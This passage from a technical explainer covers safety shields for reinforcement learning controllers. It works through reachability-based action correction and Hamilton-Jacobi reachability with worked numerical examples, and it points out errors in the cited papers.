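Geometrically, the theorem moves each face of the obstacle outward by the width of the uncertainty and then treats the action as leading to a single point. This is too cautious near corners. Suppose the obstacle fills the region where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, and the independent generators are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which form a diamond whose corners are 1 unit from its center. The theorem requires the center to have x₁ > 1 or x₂ > 1, which rules out a center at (0.8, 0.8). But that diamond does not intersect the obstacle, because all its points have x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.6 and all the obstacle's points have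 x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. An exact Minkowski sum of the obstacle and the uncertainty would remove this error, but it would have more faces and thus add constraints.

The reachable set is already somewhat conservative because its error sets cover the whole range of actions and are usually wider than necessary for a single action. Splitting the range and computing a separate reachable set for each part reduces this conservatism.

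### Checking the agent's proposal in the worked example

In the two-variable system x₁′ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w₁, x₂′ = 1.7 + u₁u₂, the unsafe set contains all states with

4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8.

An action is safe if it keeps 4x₁ + x₂ below 14 for every β₁, or keeps x₁ + 4x₂ below 8 for every β₁. Inserting the reachable set at t = 1 into the first expression gives

4x₁ + x₂ = 14.8 + 1.86a₁ + 0.5a₂ − 1.46a₁a₂ + a₁² + a₁²a₂ + 0.4β₁

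The worst case is β₁ = 1, which raises the constant to 15.2. The first condition is therefore

1.86a₁ + 0.5a₂ − 1.46a₁a₂ + a₁² + a₁²a₂ < −1.2

The same steps for x₁ + 4x₂ give the second condition:

2.34a₁ − 1.75a₂ + 1.51a₁a₂ + 0.25a₁² + 0.25a₁²a₂ < −0.3

The agent proposes the factors (0.3, 0), which correspond to the action u₁ = −0.35 and u₂ = 1. The left sides of the two conditions are then 0.65 and 0.72, so neither condition holds and the shield rejects the action.

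A rejected action can still be safe, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The action rejected here, however, is unsafe. Without noise, the exact solution of the differential equation ends at (3.53, 1.35), where 4x₁ + x₂ is 15.5 and x₁ + 4x₂ is 8.9. Noise can shift x₁ by only 0.01, so the system ends in the unsafe set whatever the noise.

### Several obstacles and the whole horizon

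The theorem applies to one reachable set and one obstacle. To cover the horizon, the shield applies it to the enclosures for whole time intervals. Kochdumper shows that these enclosures also preserve the dependence on the action.

For each pair r of a time interval and an obstacle, let S_rl be the set of factors that satisfy the condition for row l. The safe actions are those in

⋂ᵣ ⋃ₗ S_rl

The constraint uses a union because being outside one face of an obstacle is enough to avoid it, and an intersection because the system must avoid every obstacle in every time interval. The row that holds can change over time, as when a car is first behind a parked truck and later beside it.

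Most pairs of reachable set and obstacle need no constraint, because the set does not come near the obstacle. To find the pairs that do need one, Kochdumper and colleagues repeatedly split the polynomial zonotope along its longest generator and enclose the pieces in zonotopes, until an intersection can be proved or ruled out. In the worked example, only the set at the end of the horizon touches the unsafe set.

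The union usually makes the set of safe actions non-convex. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes a convex set, which guarantees a single safe action closest to the agent's proposal. Without convexity, a robot heading for the middle of a post may have two equally close corrections, one to the left and one to the right. Both are safe, but a tiny change in the proposal can switch the shield from one to the other.

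### Finding the closest safe action

The shield minimizes the squared distance between the factors of the corrected and proposed actions, subject to the conditions above. Standard optimizers require all constraints to hold at once, so they cannot handle "row 1 or row 2" directly. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore give each row a switch λ_rl that is either 0 or 1, and require exactly one switch per pair to be 1. Each row also has its own copy of the factors. Both sides of a row's inequality are multiplied by its switch, which leaves the inequality unchanged if the switch is 1 and reduces it to 0 ≤ 0 if the switch is 0. For every pair, the factors of the corrected action must equal the active row's copy.

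The result is a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous and whole-number variables. (The paper's general formula has the wrong sign on the right-hand side, but its numerical example uses the correct one.) These programs are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them quickly. With 20 pairs and four-sided obstacles, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to set the switches, although a good solver can rule out most of them without trying each one.

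For the agent's proposal (0.3, 0), Kochdumper and colleagues give the closest safe action as (0.04, 0.2), and the journal version repeats this value. These factors satisfy neither printed constraint. The left side of the second constraint is −0.24, above the limit of −0.3. Recomputing the closest safe action from the printed constraints gives factors of about (0.01, 0.19), or u₁ = −0.495 and u₂ = 1.19.

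| Factors (a₁, a₂) | Distance from proposal | First condition (below −1.2) | Second condition (below −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposal (0.3, 0) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Printed solution (0.04, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Recomputed solution (0.01, 0.19) | 0.35 | 0.11 | −0.31 |

The closest action that satisfies the first condition is about (−0.43, −0.45), at a distance of 0.86, so the optimizer sets the switch for the second condition to 1.

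The printed action is safe. Its exact end state has x₁ + 4x₂ = 7.96, and the noise adds at most 0.01. The shield cannot verify it because the computed set allows for a deviation of 0.1 in x₁. With exact reachable sets, the closest safe action would be about (0.035, 0.17), at a distance of 0.32. Over-approximation makes the correction about a tenth larger in this example.

Which action is closest also depends on the units. The program minimizes distance in the factors, which scales each component of the action by its allowed range. In the example, a change of 1 in a₁ changes u₁ by 0.5, while a change of 1 in a₂ changes u₂ by 1. Minimizing distance in u₁ and u₂ would give a different action, with factors of about (−0.07, 0.07). Scaling by the range is convenient when the components have different units, such as a speed and a steering angle, but the scaled distance does not measure how much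 a correction disturbs the task.

The polynomial constraints can produce several local minima. If the solver stops at one that is not the global minimum, the action is still guaranteed to be safe, but the correction is larger than necessary. A small correction does not always give the best performance, however. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor, and replacement performed best.

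### Faster versions of the program

A shield running on a moving robot may not have time to solve the full nonlinear program, so Kochdumper and colleagues offer a linear version that encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope. This enclosure keeps the terms that are linear in the action's factors but turns each product or power into uncertainty that the optimizer cannot control.

The conditions on the action are then linear. The program minimizes the sum of the absolute changes in the factors instead of the squared distance. It also replaces each product of a switch and a factor with a new variable, whose bounds force it to 0 when the switch is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers handle much faster.

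Kochdumper and colleagues describe the solution as close to optimal, but in the worked example it is not. The second condition becomes

2.34a₁ − 1.75a₂ < −2.31

and no allowed action satisfies the linear version of the first condition. Starting from (0.3, 0), the linear program returns about (−0.99, 0). This changes the proposal by 1.29, compared with 0.35 for the nonlinear program. Keeping the squared distance with the same linear condition gives about (−0.53, 0.62), which is still a change of 1.03.

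The loss is large here because the nonlinear terms are large. A system with linear dynamics has no such terms, so the linear program causes no loss. The shield can also test the agent's proposed action against the original nonlinear conditions first and use the linear program only if the action fails, so the simplification never causes an unnecessary intervention.

Another way to save time is to group constraints. Reachability analysis uses short time steps, so several consecutive intervals often meet the same obstacle and produce nearly identical conditions. Kochdumper and colleagues give this example:

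1.1a₁ + 0.7a₁a₂ ≤ 0.3

1.3a₁ + 0.5a₁a₂ ≤ 0.3

The coefficients lie within 0.1 of 1.2 and 0.6. For factors between −1 and 1, these deviations can change the left side by at most 0.1 + 0.1, so both conditions hold whenever

1.2a₁ + 0.6a₁a₂ ≤ 0.1

The grouped constraint replaces the original two but excludes some safe actions. At a₂ = 0, the original pair allows a₁ up to 0.23, while the grouped constraint allows it only up to 0.08. Grouping also removes switches from the program, which often saves more time than having fewer inequalities. Another option is to replace a non-convex safe region with a large convex part of it, which makes the switches unnecessary.

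Kochdumper and colleagues tested grouping in 2,000 traffic scenarios for autonomous cars. Without a shield, the trained agent collided in 10 scenarios and reached its goal in 1,907. With the shield, it had no collisions and reached its goal in 1,925, and the optimization took 0.043 s on average. With grouping, the average fell to 0.035 s, and the agent still had no collisions and reached its goal in 1,924 scenarios. The conservatism of grouping therefore made little difference in these scenarios, where the agent was rarely in danger.

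Computing time depends heavily on the shape of the safe region. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the full nonlinear program took 0.004 s on average, mainly because the safe region was convex and the program needed no switches. On a small racecar with a slower onboard computer, a simplified quadratic program took 0.14 s.

### Actions that change during the horizon

So far the action has been constant over the whole planning horizon. But a car that must swerve around an obstacle and return to its lane has to steer first one way and then the other. A shield that checks only constant actions may therefore find no safe action even when a safe maneuver exists.

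A *piecewise constant* control law divides the horizon into segments and chooses a separate action for each. At the start of a segment, the algorithm combines the current reachable set with the full set U of allowed actions and gives the new action its own factors. The factors for earlier actions stay in the set, so the final formula contains the whole sequence. With two inputs and two segments, the optimizer searches over four factors instead of two.

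In the worked example without noise, switching actions halfway can take the system to a state that no constant action reaches. If the system uses u = (−1, 2) for the first half second and then any action with u₁ = 0, it is at (2.075, −0.15) when it switches and at (4.075, 0.7) at the end. For a constant action to end at x₂ = 0.7, u₁u₂ must equal −1, and because u₂ is at most 2, u₁ is at most −0.5. The end value of x₁ is then 4 + 0.7u₁, which is at most 3.65, short of the 4.075 reached by switching.

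A *polynomial* control law changes the action smoothly. In the quadratic case,

u(t) = k₁ + k₂t + k₃t²

and the algorithm adds the coefficients k₁, k₂ and k₃ to the state, with derivatives of zero, along with a clock for t. The optimizer chooses the coefficients. It also needs a constraint that keeps u(t) within U at every moment, because coefficients that are harmless at t = 0 can exceed the motor's limits later.

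In the worked example, Kochdumper and colleagues found that a law with two constant segments reaches a larger set of states than a quadratic law, which improves the chance of finding a safe action. They still consider polynomial laws useful because sudden changes in the action can make a ride uncomfortable or wear out a machine. A third option adds feedback to either law to counteract process noise.

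The agent must propose actions of the same form as the shield's control law, so if the shield plans two segments, the agent has to propose an action for each. The robot then follows only the first part of the plan before the shield computes a new one. In the traffic scenarios, the shield planned 0.8 s ahead and replanned every 0.4 s. Replanning lets the robot respond to changes in its surroundings, but ensuring that a safe action will exist next time also requires a fail-safe plan or a safe final state.

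### Including the robot's body

The reachable set of a car usually describes the position of its center. The center can stay clear of an obstacle while a corner of the car hits it, so the shield replaces the reachable set with an *occupancy set*, which contains every point that any part of the car could occupy.

For a rectangular car with center (x₁, x₂) and heading x₃, a point on the body has the position

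(x₁ + d₁cos x₃ − d₂sin x₃, x₂ + d₁sin x₃ + d₂cos x₃)

where d₁ ranges over half the car's length in either direction and d₂ over half its width. To express this set as a polynomial zonotope, the algorithm can enclose the sine and cosine with a Taylor expansion. Alternatively, it can convert the reachable set to a Taylor model, evaluate the formula there and convert the result back with a rule from Kochdumper and Althoff.

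The safety condition must hold for every point on the body. The simplest approach is to treat d₁ and d₂ as uncertainty and represent them by independent generators, as the shield does for measurement error. But a car is much larger than a typical measurement error, and independent generators lose the connection between the action and the direction the car points.

The car in the traffic scenarios is 4.51 m long and 1.61 m wide, so when it drives straight, its body extends 0.8 m to each side of the center. If some of the available actions turn it by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the independent generators must also cover the turned car, which takes about 1.25 m to each side. The shield would then require this clearance even for an action that keeps the car straight.

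Kochdumper and colleagues instead keep the body's factors in the condition and eliminate them afterward. Their example asks for the values of a₁ and a₂ that satisfy

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₁²a₃ ≤ 1.5 for all a₃ in [−1, 1]

where a₃ describes the position on the body. Collecting the terms with a₃ gives a₁ + a₂ + (1 + a₁²)a₃. The coefficient 1 + a₁² is always positive, so the left side is largest at a₃ = 1. If the inequality holds there, it holds for every other a₃ too. The condition is therefore

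a₁² + a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5

The paper and its journal version instead give the conditions −a₁² + a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.5 and a₁² + a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.5. The second is the correct condition with the inequality reversed. The factors a₁ = a₂ = 0.5 satisfy both printed conditions, but at a₃ = 1 the original left side is 2.25, which is above 1.5. The printed conditions also reject a₁ = a₂ = 0, which is safe for every a₃.

The mistake arises because the paper uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable from a statement that *some* value of it satisfies the inequalities, while a body constraint must hold for *all* values. The method still works if it is applied to the opposite statement, that some a₃ in the range makes the left side exceed 1.5. This is true exactly when a₁² + a₁ + a₂ > 0.5, so the correct condition is a₁² + a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5. A shield that followed the printed example could approve an action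 that leads to a collision, but Theorem 1 does not depend on this step.

The shield can also find the worst case for a rectangular body directly. Once the car's position and heading are fixed, the condition for one face of an obstacle is linear in d₁ and d₂, so the point closest to violating it is always one of the car's four corners. The shield can therefore impose the condition at each corner, using the same face for all four. If the approximation of the occupancy set introduces higher powers of the body's factors, the algorithm must first enclose those terms in a zonotope, which again loses some precision.

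## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as a game against the disturbance

A shield based on forward reachable sets solves a new problem at every planning step, and sometimes it finds no action it can verify. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does most of its computation before the system starts to move. One computation finds the largest set of states from which a controller can guarantee safety, and a safety-preserving action for each state in the set.

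Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish Hamilton-Jacobi reachability from other methods by its guarantee, which covers nonlinear dynamics, input limits and every disturbance within the given bounds. Constrained reinforcement learning does not identify the safe starting states, and disturbances can leave model predictive control without a feasible plan.

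The main advantage of the backward approach is that it finds the largest possible safe set. From a state outside this set, no controller can guarantee safety against the worst disturbance, so an exact solution never rejects a safe state. A forward shield may reject one because its enclosure is too wide or because the only safe maneuver does not fit its control law. The main drawback of the backward approach is the amount of computation it requires. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that practical uses of the grid-based method have had at most six state variables.

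### From a yes-or-no question to a number

The method solves a differential equation, so it requires a measure of safety that varies continuously rather than a yes-or-no answer. It uses the *signed distance* l(x) from the state to the failure set, which is positive outside the set, zero on its boundary and negative inside. For a car approaching a wall, l is the distance s to the wall.

The outcome of a run is the smallest value l takes during the run. If the car's closest distance to the wall is 3 m, the outcome is 3. A negative outcome means the run failed at some moment. Most differential games instead add up a running cost over time, which would let a long safe stretch offset a short collision.

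The *value* V(x) is the outcome when the control makes it as large as possible and the disturbance makes it as small as possible. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, write it as

V(x) = inf_β sup_u inf_t l(x(t))

Here u is the control signal and β is the disturbance's strategy. Inf and sup extend minimum and maximum to cases where no choice attains them. V(x) is the distance from failure that the control can maintain in the worst case, so the safe states are those with V(x) ≥ 0.

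### What the disturbance can respond to

A strategy β assigns a disturbance signal to each control signal. It must be *non-anticipative*, meaning that if two control signals are identical up to some moment, β assigns them disturbances that are also identical up to that moment. The disturbance therefore cannot respond to future control inputs.

Mitchell and colleagues considered three alternatives to non-anticipative strategies. If both players fixed their entire signals in advance, the controller could not react to the state the way real controllers do. Letting the disturbance depend on future control inputs would give it information that no real disturbance has. State feedback, where each player sees only the current state, would match practice better, but it is harder to turn into a differential equation. Non-anticipative strategies never give a higher value than state feedback, so using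 them is conservative.

Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee has to cover that one too. Treating the disturbance as an opponent therefore does not mean that the wind reacts to the controller.

The disturbance's advantage matters in a system such as x′ = u·d, where u and d are each either −1 or 1 and whoever chooses last determines the direction of motion. The game also lets the disturbance jump between values at any moment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can be too pessimistic for an unknown quantity that stays constant, such as a vehicle's mass.

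### Deriving the equation from one short step

Suppose the game ends at time T, and let V(x, t) be the value when it starts from state x at time t. Dynamic programming splits the remaining time into a short step of length δ and everything after it. The smallest distance over the whole run is the smaller of the two parts' smallest distances. If both players act optimally after the step, the second part contributes the value at the new state. For small δ, this gives

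V(x, t) ≈ min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x + f(x, u, d)δ, t + δ) }

The value after the step is approximately V(x, t) + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f), where the gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable. Inserting this and subtracting V(x, t) from both sides gives

0 ≈ min{ l − V, δ(∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f) }

The minimum of two numbers is zero when one of them is zero and the other is not negative. Dividing the second number by the positive δ does not affect this, and the approximation errors vanish as δ shrinks. The result is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*:

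min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

The Hamiltonian, H = max_u min_d ∇V·f, is the highest rate of change in V that the control can guarantee against the worst disturbance. Where V equals l, the system is at least as close to failure now as it will be at any later time. Where V is smaller than l, the system will come closer to failure later, and V stays constant along the optimal trajectory until the system reaches its closest point.

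A longer horizon can only lower the value. If V stops changing as the horizon grows, ∂V/∂t becomes zero, and the resulting V(x) describes safety without a time limit.

### The braking car with a disturbance

Suppose that slopes and slippery patches change the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s². Until the car stops, its motion is s′ = −v and v′ = −b + d, with the braking rate b between 0 and 5 and the disturbance d between −1 and 1. In the worst case, full braking slows the car by only 5 − 1 = 4 m/s². For v above 0, the value without a time limit is therefore

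V(s, v) = s − v²/(2·(5 − 1)) = s − v²/8

At 10 m/s, the car needs 12.5 m to stop, compared with 10 m without the disturbance.

To check the equation, note that V has slope 1 in s and slope −v/4 in v. This gives

∇V·f = −v + (v/4)(b − d)

The control maximizes this expression with b = 5 and the disturbance minimizes it with d = 1, which gives −v + (v/4)·4 = 0. The other term, l − V = v²/8, is positive, so the minimum of the two is zero, as required.

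The finite-horizon value also satisfies the equation. If τ seconds remain and the car needs longer than that to stop, the value is s − vτ + 2τ². Its time derivative is v − 4τ, because τ shrinks as t grows, and its Hamiltonian is −v + 4τ, so the two cancel. A car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a value of 1 with a one-second horizon but −3.5 without a time limit, because the crash comes after the first second.

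### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that V has a slope at every point, but many value functions have kinks, often where two dangers are equally close. For example, a drone in a corridor with walls at x = −1 m and x = 1 m can fly at 1 m/s, but the wind can push it at 2 m/s in either direction. The wind can therefore always move it toward a wall at a net speed of 1 m/s. With τ seconds left, the value is 1 − |x| − τ, which has a kink at x = 0, where the nearest wall changes from left to right.

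Simply ignoring the kinks would allow false solutions. The Hamiltonian in this example is −|∂V/∂x|, and the function

min{ 1 − |x| − τ, 1 + 3|x| − 3τ }

has the correct values at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation wherever it has a slope. But with 0.4 s left, it gives −0.2 at the center of the corridor, where the correct value is 0.6. The false function has a V-shaped notch there.

A *viscosity solution* must pass an additional test, which uses smooth functions that touch V at a single point. The left side of the variational inequality, computed with the slopes of such a function, must be at least zero if the function touches V from above and at most zero if it touches from below. Where V is smooth, a touching function has the same slopes as V, so the two conditions together require the left side to equal zero, as in the original equation.

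The notch fails the test because a smooth function can touch it from below with slope 0 in x and time derivative 3, which makes the left side positive. The ridge of the roof passes because no smooth function can touch it from below, and any that touches it from above has a slope between −1 and 1 and time derivative 1, so 1 − |slope| is never negative.

The name "viscosity solution" comes from an older technique that adds a small smoothing term to the equation, similar to the viscosity of a fluid, and shrinks it to zero. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves that for continuous dynamics the value of the game is the only viscosity solution with the correct values at the final time.

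### The theorem of Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin

The 2005 theorem uses a slightly different equation:

∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Mitchell and colleagues proved that the backward reachable tube of the unsafe set is exactly the set of states where the viscosity solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation is zero or negative.

A game scored only at its end would miss a car that drives through a thin barrier before time T. To cover the whole time interval, the proof gives the disturbance an extra input, a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the speed of the motion. Setting the factor to 0 when the system is inside the unsafe set freezes it there until the game ends. Minimizing the product of this factor and H gives H if H is negative and 0 otherwise, which is the term min{0, H}. The extra input does not create false failures, because a slowed or frozen system visits only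 states that the original system also visits on the same path.

The solution is continuous and has a meaningful value on both sides of the tube's boundary. An older approach computes the minimum time to reach the unsafe set. This time often jumps at the boundary, which makes it hard to compute accurately, and it is constant outside the tube, so it does not show how close a safe state is to danger.

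Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on a pursuit between two identical vehicles, a problem with three state variables and a known exact solution. Across about 240,000 points on the exact boundary, the average error was below 3% of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. They also applied the method to about 1,600 cases from air traffic over northern California and Nevada. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

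### Solving the equation on a grid

A grid solver starts at the final time and works backward:

1. The engineer chooses a box in the state space and places a grid over it. For the car, 101 distances and 101 speeds make 10,201 grid points.
2. The solver sets V equal to l at every grid point.
3. It estimates the slopes of V from neighboring points. At a kink, the estimates from the left and right disagree, so the code of Mitchell and colleagues weights the neighbors in a way that prevents false oscillations.
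4. It finds the best control and the worst disturbance at each point. For the car, only the sign of the slope in v matters. If the slope is negative, the solver picks b = 5 and d = 1.
5. It adds H times the length of the time step to V, and substitutes l wherever l is smaller than the result.

The solver repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches the start of the horizon or V stops changing. To keep the calculation stable, Mitchell and colleagues use a Lax-Friedrichs scheme, which averages the slopes from the two sides and adds a smoothing term.

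For the car at 10 m/s, three steps of 0.1 s with the simple scheme lower the value from s to s − 1, then s − 1.96, then s − 2.88. The exact value after 0.3 s is s − 2.82. The 6 cm error occurs because the simple scheme holds the slopes constant during each step, and a more accurate time-stepping scheme reduces it. The exact value at this speed settles at s − 12.5 once the horizon reaches 2.5 s, the time the car needs to stop in the worst case.

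The numerical error in this example makes the result more cautious. This may not be true in other cases, so a strict guarantee also needs a margin larger than the error.

### The least restrictive filter

Fisac and colleagues use the value function to protect a system while any learning algorithm controls it. Their filter applies the rule

action = the agent's action if V(x) > 0, and u*(x) otherwise

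where u*(x) is the control that maximizes the worst-case rate ∇V·f. For the car, u* is full braking. At 10 m/s, the agent can do anything it likes until the wall is 12.5 m away.

This is enough because the state changes continuously, so it can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary V = 0. There, u* prevents the value from falling, whatever the disturbance does.

A digital controller acts only at intervals. If the interval is 0.1 s, a car at 10 m/s travels a meter between checks and could cross the boundary. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a discrete-time filter that allows the agent's action only if the next state has a value of at least zero for every possible disturbance.

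An engineer can also make the filter intervene earlier, for example at V = 2, which keeps a 2 m margin for the car. Fisac and colleagues prove that the control can keep the system inside any region V ≥ α with α ≥ 0. This guarantee requires the assumed disturbance bound to be correct only where V = α, not in the whole state space.

The main weakness of the least restrictive filter is that it intervenes abruptly. Suppose the agent never brakes and the actual disturbance is zero. When the wall is 12.5 m away, the filter brakes at 5 m/s², although 4 m/s² would keep the car on the boundary. The value becomes positive, the agent regains control and stops braking, and the car immediately returns to the boundary. The brakes switch rapidly between full force and none, which is called chattering.

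One remedy is to use action projection at the boundary, which *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) calls the smooth least restrictive filter. This does not help the car, because full braking is the only action at the boundary that is safe against the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues also considered this kind of projection but preferred u*, because u* raises the predicted value most and so leaves more room for errors in the model.

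Other filters act before the boundary by limiting how fast the value may fall. They may require, for example, that the worst-case rate of change be at least −γV, where γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. With γ = 1 per second, the condition for the car is

b ≥ 5 − 4V/v

At 10 m/s, this requires no braking at 25 m from the wall, 2 m/s² at 20 m, 4 m/s² at 15 m and full braking at 12.5 m. The car slows down gradually, but this filter restricts the agent in states where the least restrictive filter would not.

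This condition treats V as a control barrier function. Oh and colleagues prove that, in discrete time, the exact value function is a valid barrier function on the entire safe set, so the smoother filter does not give up any safe states. They also compared the two filters on a simulated four-legged robot under adversarial pushes, using a neural network to approximate the value function. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with the smoother filter, 38% with the least restrictive filter and 16% with no filter. Both filters would guarantee safety if the values were exact. They attribute the gap to the least restrictive filter intervening only at the last minute, which amplifies the effect of network errors.

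### Five tasks and the generalized reach-avoid task

Avoiding failure is one of five standard tasks that Hirsch and colleagues list. They describe each task using up to three functions: r is positive inside a target, q is positive while the system satisfies its constraints, and ℓ is positive inside a set where the system should be at the final time. The target and the constraints may change over time.

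| Task | What the system must do | Functions used |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal set | Be in a given set at the final time | ℓ |
| Reach | Enter the target by the final time | r |
| Avoid | Satisfy the constraints until the final time | q |
| Constrained terminal set | Be in the set at the final time and satisfy the constraints until then | ℓ, q |
| Reach-avoid | Enter the target by the final time and satisfy the constraints until it does | r, q |
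| Generalized reach-avoid | Complete either of the two previous tasks | ℓ, r, q |

The new task, generalized reach-avoid, has the equation

min{ q − V, max{ r − V, ∂V/∂t + H } } = 0, with V(x, T) = min{ q, max{ r, ℓ } }

Each of the other five follows from a suitable choice of functions. For example, if r is −∞, there is no target and the inner maximum is ∂V/∂t + H. If q = l as well, the result is the equation for the braking car.

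The differential equation is older than the new task. Margellos and Lygeros used dynamic programming to show that the value of a reach-avoid game is the unique viscosity solution of a variational inequality. In *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) then derived the form with two nested limits for targets and constraints that change over time. Hirsch and colleagues add the free function ℓ in the terminal condition and show that every sufficiently regular solution of the equation is the value of some generalized reach-avoid task.

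Solving the reach-avoid and constrained terminal-set tasks separately and taking the better result can miss states from which the control can guarantee at least one of them. Hirsch and colleagues give the example x′ = u + d, where the control u is between 0 and 1 and the disturbance d is between −1 and 1. The system starts at x = −2 and must either enter the target between −1 and 1 within 4 seconds or be below 1 when the time is up. A constant disturbance of −1 keeps it out of the target, and a constant disturbance of 1 pushes it beyond 1 by the end, so the disturbance can prevent either task on its own. It cannot prevent both at once, because any path from −2 that ends at 1 or above must pass through the target.

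The function ℓ can also link tasks in time, by using the value of a later task as the terminal condition of an earlier one. In a simulated warehouse, either robot A must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or the slower robot B must reach it within 40. The solver first computes the value of A's task for the last 20 seconds, then uses it as the terminal condition for the first 40. In one run, B was too far away to arrive in time and was blocking A's path, so the controller moved B aside to let A reach the shelf.

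A reach-avoid value does not depend on what happens after the system enters the target. A car that enters a parking zone at full speed and then hits the wall behind it still completes the task. To rule this out, the engineer can define the target to include only states from which the car can stop before the wall.

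## Multi-time reachability, which covers all start and end times in one solution

The reach-avoid equations allow the target and the obstacles to move, but each solution applies to a single end time. The solver starts from the positions of these sets at that time and works backward, which gives the backward reachable tube for every earlier start time. A different end time requires a new solution.

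This hardly matters when the target stands still and the dynamics stay the same, because the tube then depends only on how much time is available. The states that can reach the target between 0 and 5 s are the same as those that can reach it between 2 and 7 s, and one solution with a long horizon contains all the tubes. With a moving target or a changing ocean current, these tubes differ, and covering 100 end times takes 100 solutions.

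*Hamilton-Jacobi Multi-Time Reachability* (Doshi, Bhabra and colleagues, 2022) obtains all of these tubes from one solution. For every state and start time, its value function gives the earliest time at which the system can reach the target. The system can reach it by an end time tf if and only if this earliest time is no later than tf.

Suppose a vehicle on a line can move at up to 1 m/s in either direction, and the target is at position 6 − 0.5t. If the vehicle starts from 0 at t = 0 and drives toward the target at full speed, it is at position t after t seconds. It meets the target when t = 6 − 0.5t, which gives t = 4.

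### Altered dynamics and costs

To record the arrival, Doshi and colleagues change the dynamics so that a state that enters the target or an obstacle never leaves it:

x′ = g_O(x, t) inside an obstacle

x′ = g_T(x, t) inside the target but outside all obstacles

x′ = f(x, u, t) everywhere else

The functions g_O and g_T move a point along with the obstacle or target that contains it. If the set keeps its shape and does not rotate, the function equals the set's velocity, so g_T = −0.5 in the example.

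The altered dynamics only preserve the fact that the vehicle reached the target or hit an obstacle. The real vehicle does not have to follow them. In one of the paper's tests, the target is three times as fast as the vehicle, so the vehicle could not keep up.

The running cost is −α per unit of time inside the target and 0 elsewhere, where α is a positive constant. At the final time T, a terminal cost is added. It is infinite inside an obstacle and otherwise equals the distance to the target. For a path that avoids all obstacles, the total cost is therefore

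(distance to the target at T) − α · (time spent in the target)

The value J(x, t) is the lowest total cost that any control can achieve from state x at time t. Lower values are better, unlike in the value functions for avoiding failure, where positive values meant safety.

### The three cases of the value function

Suppose the system can reach the target by T without hitting an obstacle, and t* is its earliest possible arrival time. It then stays in the target from t* to T, so its final distance is 0 and its total cost is −α(T − t*). No control can achieve a lower cost, because distances cannot be negative and the system cannot arrive before t*.

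If the system can avoid the obstacles but cannot reach the target by T, its running cost is always 0. The value is then the smallest distance from the target that it can achieve at time T.

If every control leads into an obstacle, the altered dynamics keep the system there until T, and the value is infinite. Together, the three cases are:

| What the system can do from x at time t | J(x, t) |
|---|---|
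| Reach the target by T, at the earliest at t* | −α(T − t*) |
| Avoid the obstacles, but not reach the target by T | Smallest possible distance from the target at T |
| Neither | ∞ |

In classical reachability, usually only the sign of the value matters. In multi-time reachability, a negative value gives the arrival time and a positive one shows how close the system can get to the target.

### The resulting equation

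The equation follows from the same short-step argument as for the braking car. With running cost l, altered dynamics f_a and a step of length δ, the value satisfies

J(x, t) ≈ min_u { l·δ + J(x + f_a·δ, t + δ) }

The same expansion as before gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*:

∂J/∂t + min_u [ l + ∇J·f_a ] = 0

Inserting the altered dynamics and the running cost gives one equation for each region:

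∂J/∂t = α − ∇J·g_T inside the target but outside all obstacles

∂J/∂t = −∇J·g_O inside an obstacle

∂J/∂t = −min_u ∇J·f(x, u, t) everywhere else

The solver sets J to the terminal cost at time T and works backward to time 0. The 2014 method of Fisac, Chen and colleagues compares the value with separate target and constraint functions throughout the calculation. Doshi and colleagues instead build the target and constraint sets into the dynamics.

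The altered dynamics and the running cost jump at the edge of the target, and the terminal cost is infinite in obstacles. Standard uniqueness theorems for viscosity solutions assume continuous dynamics. Doshi and colleagues rely on the standard theory without proving that it covers these jumps. Support for the method therefore comes from the direct argument about the three cases and from numerical tests.

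### Reading tubes and travel times from the solution

The system can reach the target by tf if t* ≤ tf. Since J = −α(T − t*), this is the same as J ≤ −α(T − tf). The backward reachable tube for start time t and end time tf is therefore

{ x : J(x, t) ≤ −α(T − tf) }

Solving J = −α(T − t*) for the arrival time gives t* = T + J/α. The *time to reach*, which is the duration of the fastest trip, is then

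D(x, t) = T + J(x, t)/α − t

This formula applies only to states that can reach the target by T.

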